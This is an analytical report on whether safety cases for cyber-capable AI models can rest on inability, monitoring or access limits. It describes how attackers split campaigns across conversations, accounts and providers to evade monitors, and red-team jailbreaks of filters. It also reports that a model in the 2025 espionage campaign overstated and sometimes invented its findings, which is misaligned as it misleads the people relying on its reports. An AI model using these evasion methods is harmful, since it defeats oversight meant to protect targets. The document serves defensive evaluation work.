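With a better baseline, a new model can pass the test even though it is quite capable. If freely available models can already raise a non-expert to apprentice level, the new model can't add that improvement. The developer may be right that its model adds little, but that claim depends on what other models can do, and it holds only if the new model offers nothing that they lack.

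Nobody can test every combination of tools. A developer could instead find the steps where attackers now get stuck and test how much the model helps people with each one, while giving them generous help with everything else. Human uplift experiments would suit this, although they are expensive and hard to run well.

Even then, the test would measure only skill. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs to account for larger and more frequent attacks. An apprentice who learns nothing from a model might still use it to attack many more targets in the same time.

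### Which models can still make the claim?

The best-known evidence of how quickly inability was disappearing is in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which reports that scores on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said that it would plan as though each new model could reach High, the level below Critical in its policy. By September 2026, it had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because scores were too close to the maximum to be useful, and Anthropic had dropped another cyber benchmark, CyberGym, for the same reason.

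Both companies have moved to harder tests, but a low score on a hard test proves less than a low score on an easy one. If a model fails an easy test, it can probably do nothing harder, which supports a broad claim of inability. If it passes the easy test and fails a hard one, the developer can claim only that it can't carry out the most difficult attacks, and many serious attacks are easier.

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Luna as High in cybersecurity and gives it safeguards to match, even though it scored zero on recently disclosed flaws. Its test results may support the claim that it isn't Critical, but they don't support the claim that it would be safe with no safeguards.

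The models in the next table are all Anthropic's. The figures come from Anthropic's tests with safeguards off.

| Model | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | Success rate on multi-stage attack scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | not reported | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 22 | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 131 | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 132 | 221 | 47.0% |

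Sonnet 5, a mid-tier model from June 2026, has the best case for inability in this group, at least for attacks that need a new exploit. Even so, Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, came out in September with cyber limits that Anthropic had previously reserved for its best models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*). Inability may still be enough for older and smaller models, but OpenAI doesn't rely on inability alone for any GPT-6 model, and neither does Anthropic for its recent Sonnet and Opus models.

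### Can a developer create inability?

A developer could try to build a model that is good at everything except cyber attacks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The announcement doesn't describe the method or how well it worked.

The effort may have had some effect, if cyber skill normally rises with coding skill. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, while the commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the two models' cyber skills to be similar. There is no public comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the effort, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much difference it made.

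However much Anthropic reduced Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, the model could still complete some expert-level tasks. Its average pass rate on the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks was 48.6%, according to Digital Watch. Two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 68.6% and 52.4%. Anthropic didn't rely on the reduction alone, and released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block prohibited and high-risk cyber requests.

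A milder approach is to leave cyber tasks out of training. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and that Opus 5's cyber performance rose anyway. Opus 4.8 built a working Firefox exploit in 8.8% of attempts, and Opus 5, released about two months later, did so in 52.4%. The same thing had happened with Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute sees it as a broader trend.

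Opus 5 remained clearly worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits, so leaving out the training may have delayed that skill, but any delay was short. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Opus 5.5 followed later that month, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document.

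Filtering the training data would face the same difficulty. A developer can remove descriptions of attacks and working exploits, but a model that understands code well may work out much of what is missing. Users can also supply the missing knowledge, for example by giving the model documents. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove a good deal of programming knowledge, which would ruin the model for ordinary customers. This would also hurt defenders, since most security work is dual use. OpenAI lists restricting knowledge among the safeguards it can't rely on alone.

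Filtering is still attractive for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor those models or block requests to them. To claim inability on this basis, a developer would have to show that the skill was absent and not merely suppressed. If a little extra training or a few reference documents bring the skill back, the model was never unable in the sense the template requires. The developer would then have to treat filtering as one more safeguard and estimate how much work it takes to undo its effect.

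## Can monitoring carry the claim?

A developer whose model can do serious harm can still monitor how people use it. Monitoring's main advantage over refusal is that it can draw on more evidence. Refusal is based on the current conversation, while a monitor can compare that conversation with the account's other activity or with other accounts, and can reach a different verdict weeks later. Task decomposition hides a campaign by keeping its purpose out of each request, so a monitor that examines the requests together might expose the campaign.

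Many monitors don't do this. They judge one conversation at a time, as a refusal does, and can miss the same campaigns.

### How OpenAI monitors Astra for misuse

OpenAI assesses the risk of cyber misuse at the level of whole operations and campaigns. Its worst cases for GPT-6 Astra are a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. Monitoring for such misuse has five main parts.

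| Part | What it examines | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Activation classifiers | The model's internal activity as it writes, in higher-risk uses | A pause while a second check decides whether the content is harmful |
| Topic classifiers | The messages in every conversation | Referral of cyber or biology content to the safety reasoner |
| Safety reasoner | The content referred to it | A blocked response |
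| Wider monitoring context | More of the activity of accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Detection of abuse that a narrower view could miss |
| Account enforcement | An account's behaviour over time | Closer review, tighter limits, suspension or a ban |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The classifiers check them for patterns that suggest the model is about to produce harmful output. The safety reasoner is a slower language model that compares content with a list of threats. It also blocks some work that refusal training alone would allow, such as large-scale automated searches for software flaws by people without trusted access.

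Only the wider context and the account enforcement cover more than one conversation, and both depend on earlier suspicion. OpenAI widens the context for accounts it has already assessed as higher risk, and it escalates accounts that reach a risk threshold in its monitoring. A clumsy attacker will soon trigger both measures, but someone who splits a campaign well across conversations may not, because each conversation gives the monitors little reason for suspicion. However, the thresholds can include patterns of behavior, and OpenAI's examples include repeated attempts to chain exploits together.

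OpenAI tests the monitor on difficult cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples. It reports that the safety reasoner's performance is comparable to GPT-5.5's. This kind of test shows how well the monitor recognises a harmful conversation, but a claim about campaigns also requires evidence of how often it would connect conversations that each look harmless.

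### How well do monitors detect harm?

Within a single session, monitors can now detect misuse accurately with little extra computing. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads the activations of Reflection AI's Beam model at every token. In sessions where Beam or another model worked as an agent, the classifier detected 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. A general-purpose language model that read the text instead of the activations, calibrated to the same target, detected 72.7% of the harmful passages. With one extra graphics processor, the classifier reduced Beam's output by 0.6%.

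Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but for 16 of the 88 harmful goals at least one success still went unflagged. The attacker had received no feedback from the classifier, so someone who could adapt to it might do better. The main test also left out passages that the labelling model couldn't confidently classify as harmful or harmless, which are probably the ones that matter most in security work.

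A monitor that follows a user across sessions faces a harder problem. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study that found only a modest gain from splitting cyber questions, examines this problem with a method called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. A stateful defence remembers earlier requests. The method is meant to measure uplift and detectability together, which earlier tests did badly. Weak models could answer many of the questions in those tests, so a strong model had little to add. Models with safety training also answered almost every question in one leading set, so an attacker had almost no refusals to avoid.

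The method generates questions and keeps a question only if weak models get it wrong, models with safety training refuse it, and strong models willing to answer it agree on the answer. This agreement substitutes for checking the answer. The method produced two datasets, one on biology and one on cybersecurity. Only about 1% of the candidates passed the filters, which left 50 biology questions.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measure detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A standard filter's AUC was 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of each raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

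The researchers then had a model judge each user's most suspicious requests together, up to 30 at a time. The score on split requests rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained filter, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model. Keeping a record of each user's requests therefore helps, but mainly if the model that reads it is good enough to connect them. The paper concludes that stateful defences are promising but that attackers can still often defeat them. An attacker who adapts to the monitor can force its operator to accept many more false alarms. The models in these detection tests are old, and the tests used questions and answers, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how well a current monitor would follow an agent through an intrusion.

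Attackers can also use several accounts, which a per-user record doesn't cover. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for this case. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads that material together and decides whether it belongs to one attack. Most requests never reach this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

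The next table compares this monitor with one that uses the same language model but judges each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
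| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor also caught attacks up to about 30% earlier. During two months of testing by six people who could see how it worked, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of them across accounts. These are real improvements, but the study counts a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses even one harmful request, so an attacker might lose one piece of work and carry on. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say their monitor helps with distributed misuse but doesn't solve it.

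### Base rates and false alarms

Both monitors in that comparison did worse when harmful conversations were rarer, and on a real service such conversations are likely to be much rarer than one in a hundred.

Suppose that a service has a million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and that its monitor detects 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. This would be a good monitor by the standards of the experiments above. It would miss five malicious accounts and flag the other 95, along with 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

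| False-alarm rate | Malicious accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Perfect detection would add only five correct flags. For a flag to be useful evidence of an attack, the developer has to reduce false alarms, but a stricter threshold usually lets more attackers through.

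If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each flag in the first row, the whole list takes about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. A second automated check could shorten the list. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 90 malicious and 100 legitimate accounts would remain. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a penetration tester's work resembles an attacker's and neither check can determine whether the tester has permission.

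For the same reason, false alarms fall mostly on defenders. At the setting described above, Alfano and colleagues' classifier flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but 5.73% of a separate set of harmless cybersecurity requests. A low overall false-alarm rate can hide an even larger difference. If 10,000 of the legitimate accounts in the example belonged to security workers, the monitor could flag half of them and 0.5% of the other legitimate accounts, and its overall rate would still be about 1%.

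False alarms also accumulate over time. At a rate of 0.56% per session, a user who runs 100 sessions has about a 43% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. In practice the errors would cluster on the same people, so fewer users would be affected, but those users would get repeated flags. A developer who judges accounts over weeks therefore can't treat one flag as proof and has to set a separate threshold for the whole account.

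A flag that leads only to extra monitoring has little effect on a legitimate user, while one that leads to a ban may stop their work. OpenAI has other responses between these, including an invitation to apply for trusted access, and calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where so much work is dual use. It also lets businesses that build products on its models label their end users' traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. Even so, OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long agent tasks with no obvious connection to security.

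Mild responses make false alarms tolerable, but they also leave a real attacker at work while the review goes on.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is also the best-known test of monitoring against a real operation. The attackers split up the work and lied about its purpose. The human attackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, and they had Claude map networks, look for and exploit flaws, try stolen passwords, and sort through data.

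Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At the attack's peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day after publication. Volume and persistence are visible only across many requests, so this is good evidence that monitoring can find what refusals miss.

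Detection came too late for the few organisations that the attackers got into. Claude had already extracted data from some of them, and the attackers seem to have given other teams lasting access to the networks, which banning a Claude account doesn't end.

The investigation lasted ten days, during which Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed only one to four hours to get from a first scan to a foothold in a network, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed. Afterwards, the company improved its cyber classifiers and began to develop systems for earlier detection.

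Several security specialists criticised the report. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) points out that it contains no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports the same complaint from Kevin Beaumont, while another researcher, Daniel Card, called the affair "a marketing stunt". According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

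Others doubted that Claude could have done so much. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refuses to believe that attackers get more out of these models than everyone else does. Researchers cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* had found that agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, which partly supports these doubts.

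The doubt about what models can do is weaker now that Astra completes long attack scenarios in tests. The lack of technical detail matters more here, because outsiders can't check what Anthropic's monitoring caught or missed. Even if the report is entirely accurate, one detected campaign doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others went undetected.

### Several accounts, several providers

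An attacker can spread work across multiple accounts, and the espionage campaign involved more than one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues reply that each new account takes effort and perhaps another means of payment, and that moving between accounts may create a pattern the developer can detect. They suggest that stronger identity checks would make new accounts harder to open. The cross-account monitor addresses the problem more directly, as long as the pieces of the attack still resemble one another.

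Neither reply helps when an attacker spreads the work across different companies' models or does some of it with a privately run model. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only what people do with Claude. Companies could share what they learn about attackers, as Anthropic says it did with industry partners in this case. Sharing may help in a long investigation, but it is unlikely to be fast enough to stop an intrusion that takes hours.

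A developer can fairly limit its safety case to what its own model contributes, but that contribution can still be large. If the model supplies the one difficult step and other models do the rest, the developer's records may contain only a single, ordinary-looking programming task.

### Privacy and stored records

A developer needs a record of customers' conversations to judge a pattern over weeks. Many customers have good reasons not to want such a record kept. Security firms have especially strong ones, because their conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in their clients' systems, and a thief who obtained the record could use those flaws to break in.

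The developer can limit what it keeps. An activation classifier works while the model is writing and needs no archive. The account-level monitor of Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues keeps at most 30 requests per user. These are the requests that looked most dangerous, so they may also be the most sensitive. The developer could store only scores or short summaries, but reviewers would then find it harder to tell attackers from defenders.

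OpenAI has accepted a similar trade-off in a separate system that monitors Astra for actions outside its user's instructions. The system complies with OpenAI's promises to some customers not to retain their data, so OpenAI can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

### What a safety case would have to show

The useful quantity for a safety case is the share of campaigns that monitoring stops before serious harm. This is the product of the share of campaigns that the monitoring covers, the share of those that it detects, and the share of detections that lead to effective action in time. If these were, for illustration, 80%, 90% and 70%, monitoring would stop about half of all campaigns, even though the developer could truthfully report a detection rate of 90%.

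To establish coverage, the developer has to say how much of the model's use the monitors examine, which accounts and sessions they can connect, and how long it keeps the records. If it keeps them for a month, the case can't rely on them to connect the parts of a three-month campaign. The developer also has to estimate how much of a campaign an attacker could move elsewhere, and whether the rest would still look suspicious.

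How quickly monitoring must work depends on the harm. If the danger is a new exploit, the harm is largely done once the user has a working copy, because banning the user doesn't take it back. Astra needed less than two days for each of its exploits in OpenAI's tests, so a review that looks for patterns over weeks would come too late. The claim would then depend on monitors that can interrupt the model as it works. Slower methods have more time to catch a spying operation that needs months of access, although its first victims may lose data on the first day.

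The best evidence would come from red teams that run whole campaigns against the complete system, including its human review. They would record how far they got before the developer stopped them and whether they could start again from a new account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues measure something close to this when they count the attacker's turns before the first flagged turn, but a safety case needs the time until the attacker can no longer continue. The calculation by Clymer and colleagues could then include the delay caused by a ban, along with the time needed to get past refusals.

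The developer should run these tests at the thresholds it uses in production and report false alarms for security workers separately. Otherwise it could pass with a monitor so strict that the developer would have to relax it as soon as those workers complained.

On current evidence, monitoring can support a safety claim about long, busy campaigns in which the attacker has to return to the model many times. It gives much weaker support when a single session can produce the dangerous result, or when the attacker needs only one inconspicuous piece of help.

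## Can limits on access carry the claim?

If an attacker can't use a capable model, it doesn't matter how well they split up the work or how slowly a monitor reacts. A developer can keep the model from the public, send security questions to a weaker model, or unlock dangerous skills only for verified users. Anthropic and OpenAI between them used all three methods in 2026.

### Keeping the model from the public

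When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix such flaws before attackers had similar models.

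Anthropic gave model access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic paid for up to $100 million of usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

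In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements first, and a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

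Withholding a model is the simplest answer to task decomposition, because outsiders can't send it even the harmless-looking pieces. Nobody has to decide which requests are acceptable, but the developer has to show that its partners are trustworthy, that they protect their accounts, and that nobody can steal the model. In the system card for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unprotected biology skills, for example by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Stealing the weights would also give the state the model's cyber skills. Anthropic doesn't believe that such states are currently making this a priority.

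But withholding a model leaves out most defenders. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, while Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion. A company that spends heavily on a model also wants to sell it. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, it released a model of this class to the public.

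### Handing flagged requests to a weaker model

In that release, Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, and everyone got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with those safeguards on. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it, and the user is told about the switch.

How much this hinders an attacker depends on how much worse Opus 4.8 is. The system card compares the two underlying models with safeguards off.

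| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Average progress flags on ExploitBench, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Open-source targets where the model gained at least the ability to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Open-source targets where it caused at least a crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |

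Opus 4.8's success rate is about 90% lower than the stronger model's at building Firefox exploits, but only about 7% lower at reproducing known flaws. Fallback to Opus 4.8 therefore mainly limits an attacker's ability to build exploits. The Firefox test was easier than an attack on a real browser, because the models started from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found and the test left out some of the browser's defences.

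Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. This doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is safe, so any weakness in the safety case for Opus 4.8 also applies to Fable 5.

#### Why a topic filter helps against splitting

A filter for harmful requests can miss a piece of an attack that looks innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a broader filter, whose classifiers block ambiguous security work, such as looking for flaws, as well as clearly harmful requests and the margin of safety mentioned earlier. An attacker who asks for help finding a bug may still get the weaker model, even with the purpose well hidden, because the request is visibly about security.

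The developer can use such a broad filter partly because false alarms harm users less with fallback than with refusal. A user whose legitimate request is flagged still gets an answer from a capable model.

Anthropic tested the filter against an automated attacker that could split a task into smaller pieces and start again after a block. The attacker, built from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short cyber task. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually do, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

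This is good evidence that a topic filter makes splitting harder within one service. The tasks were mostly simple, though, and the result doesn't cover an attacker who takes the blocked pieces to another company's model. Human experts also got further than the automated attacker on some tests:

- The AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack out of the model, but not reliably a whole one.
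- Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got a Firefox exploit from a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, after five days spent adapting an earlier jailbreak to the launch version.
- A public contest on a similar system drew about 100,000 attempts, of which two succeeded, both on simpler tasks.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, this would count as a delay of days, which is a serious obstacle for a casual criminal but a small one for a state.

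#### What the filter can't recognise

The filter depends on recognising the topic. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs when Anthropic tested the model on ExploitBench, but building exploits is plainly security work. Much of a real campaign is ordinary programming and administration, which Fable 5 does with its full capability, so an attacker could combine Fable 5 with a weaker model, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

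That combination would have been little help in the Firefox test, where the difficult part was also easy to recognise. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely turned that control into a working exploit. Fallback protects less against campaigns that need no new exploit.

Legitimate work also triggers these broad safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes biology and other restricted subjects. As with a monitor's false alarms, the average is a poor guide to how often security teams are affected.

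#### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial model. It later reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the filter failed, but the attacker gained nothing that the fallback model would have withheld. For a safety case built on fallback, what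 the attacker gains matters more than how many requests get past the filter.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it says that US government researchers who tested the safeguards also found them extraordinarily strong. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the resulting situation between the company and the administration "a fragile truce".

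#### When the weaker model catches up

Falling back to a weaker model protects against misuse only as long as that model stays much weaker. In June, Anthropic's rule was to fall back to the most recent Opus model. Mythos 5 was about ten times as likely as Opus 4.8 to build a Firefox exploit, but only 1.7 times as likely as Opus 5, which came out later in the summer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the newest Mythos model scored 76.3% on a test of long attack scenarios, while Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%.

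If a developer kept updating the fallback model in this way, flagged requests would soon go to a model nearly as dangerous as the main one. Protection would then come from the fallback model's own safeguards. The developer could instead keep an old model for flagged requests, but legitimate users would notice the difference more with every release.

### Unlocking skills for verified users

OpenAI unlocks much of GPT-6 Astra's blocked exploit-building through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, also called Daybreak access. Daybreak Blue, the programme's setting for defenders, raised Astra's completion of proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, from 2.4% to 92%. OpenAI reports that it also raised completion of cyber red-teaming tasks from 7.4% to 76.9%, and that Astra completed every task in a test of finding, analysing and patching flaws.

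Astra fully completes only 3.5% of the arbitrary cyber requests in a separate test, even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the programme expands defensive work without allowing everything else.

By these figures, a Daybreak Blue user is about 38 times as likely as an ordinary user to get a proof-of-concept exploit from the same model. The safety claim for that skill therefore depends on who holds the account. OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations. Individual members get only standard access unless they turn on stronger account security, and OpenAI is also restricting access by high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions.

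Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and confirming that flaws are real, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, for up to 75 users per organisation. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access. All levels prohibit extortion and mass destruction of data, among other activities.

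### What verification must prove

A model can rarely check who is asking or what authority they have, so verification is meant to supply those facts from outside the conversation.

| What must be true | Evidence that Anthropic asks for | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants are who they claim to be | Photo identification, and registration details for an organisation | Someone uses a false or borrowed identity |
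| They do real security work | For Red Team Access, evidence such as accreditation, certified testers or credit for a published flaw | A qualified tester commits a crime |
| They have permission to attack the target | In-house and government red teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance | A tester goes beyond what the owner approved |
| The person using the account is the one Anthropic approved | Strong login checks and, for Red Team Access, company-controlled devices | Someone takes over a device or shares access |

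Permission is the hardest of these to prove, and it is usually what makes an attack legal. It covers a particular target at a particular time, while Anthropic approves an organisation for continuing use. To check permission fully, a developer would need to see the contract for each test and confirm that the model attacked only the systems named in it. Neither company describes doing this for every job. They rely on the applicant's honesty, backed by monitoring and the threat of losing access.

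### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised trusted identities and use outside an approved scope. A trusted account becomes more valuable to a thief as the difference between ordinary and trusted access grows.

The risk also grows with the programme. Suppose that 200 organisations each have 25 approved users, and that each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the account or losing control of it. With 5,000 users, the chance of at least one such case in a year is

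1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000,

or about 39%, if the cases are independent. With 200,000 users, the developer should expect about 20 cases a year. These rates are invented, and real cases would probably cluster, because a thief who breaks into one company may take over several accounts. But the problem is general. A programme large enough for the hundreds of thousands of defenders whom Anthropic has in mind can't plausibly keep out every attacker.

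A developer can reduce the harm from each case of misuse. Anthropic limits the number of users at the higher levels of access, requires data retention in most cases and can withdraw access at any time. Like monitoring, these measures work best against prolonged misuse and do little against someone who needs only one exploit.

Another option is to give users the results without the model. Since August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Security product has used Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs, because they can't steer the model towards an attack. Users also can't choose how to split up a task. A list of flaws is still sensitive, so it matters that the customer owns the code.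 The product also can't replace open-ended work such as penetration testing.

### The burden on small defenders

Verification is easiest for organisations that already have a reputation. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single recognised proof, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. It must also confirm that it uses background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access.

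Applicants also have to wait. Anthropic aims to review applications in two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer. A company responding to an attack can't wait weeks, and the delay doesn't slow down criminals who use unrestricted models, because they don't have to apply.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. This gives two private companies influence over competition in the security industry. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be better suited to run large projects of this kind in the long term.

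Some of this burden is easing. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, about a third of the original price of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. Trusted access is also better for defenders than a model that refuses everyone. But if small organisations remain without access while attackers find other tools, the restriction could leave those organisations less protected than a wider release would.

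### Other models and resold access

Attackers are already using other tools. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models, which they can run without a developer's permission, or illicitly resold access.

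An open model lets an attacker avoid the developer's access rules altogether. When access is resold, the rules fail, because the person using the account is not the customer the developer accepted. Most accounts for sale presumably have the ordinary safeguards, but verified accounts could be sold on the same market.

The centre also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Limits on the strongest models therefore don't stop AI from making ordinary attacks easier. But access limits may still be keeping many attackers from developing new exploits against well-defended systems, since the finding doesn't show that they have found a substitute for Mythos 5 for that work.

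Limits on access probably won't support the claim for long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had a comparable model, Astra, by September, though with safeguards. Once any developer publishes the weights of a model with these cyber skills, neither access limits nor refusals will protect against their misuse.

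### One model and the whole world

Limits on access to a model can support the claim that releasing it adds little to the danger without supporting the broader claim that serious attacks with AI are unlikely. Better substitutes for the model strengthen the first claim but weaken the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers would cause 10 major incidents a year without a certain model and 12 with it, so the model adds 2. A year later, open models have improved, and attackers would cause 30 incidents without the model and 31 with it. The model now adds only 1, so its safety case looks better, although the number of incidents has more than doubled.

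Several developers can also make the first claim at once and all be right. If attackers have access to two equally capable models, removing either one changes little because they can switch to the other, but removing both might prevent many attacks. Anthropic defended Fable 5 this way in June, saying that its safeguards made the risks comparable to those of models already on the market. That is a reasonable defence of one release, but a government that accepted it from every company could end up with a level of risk it would never have approved in a single decision.

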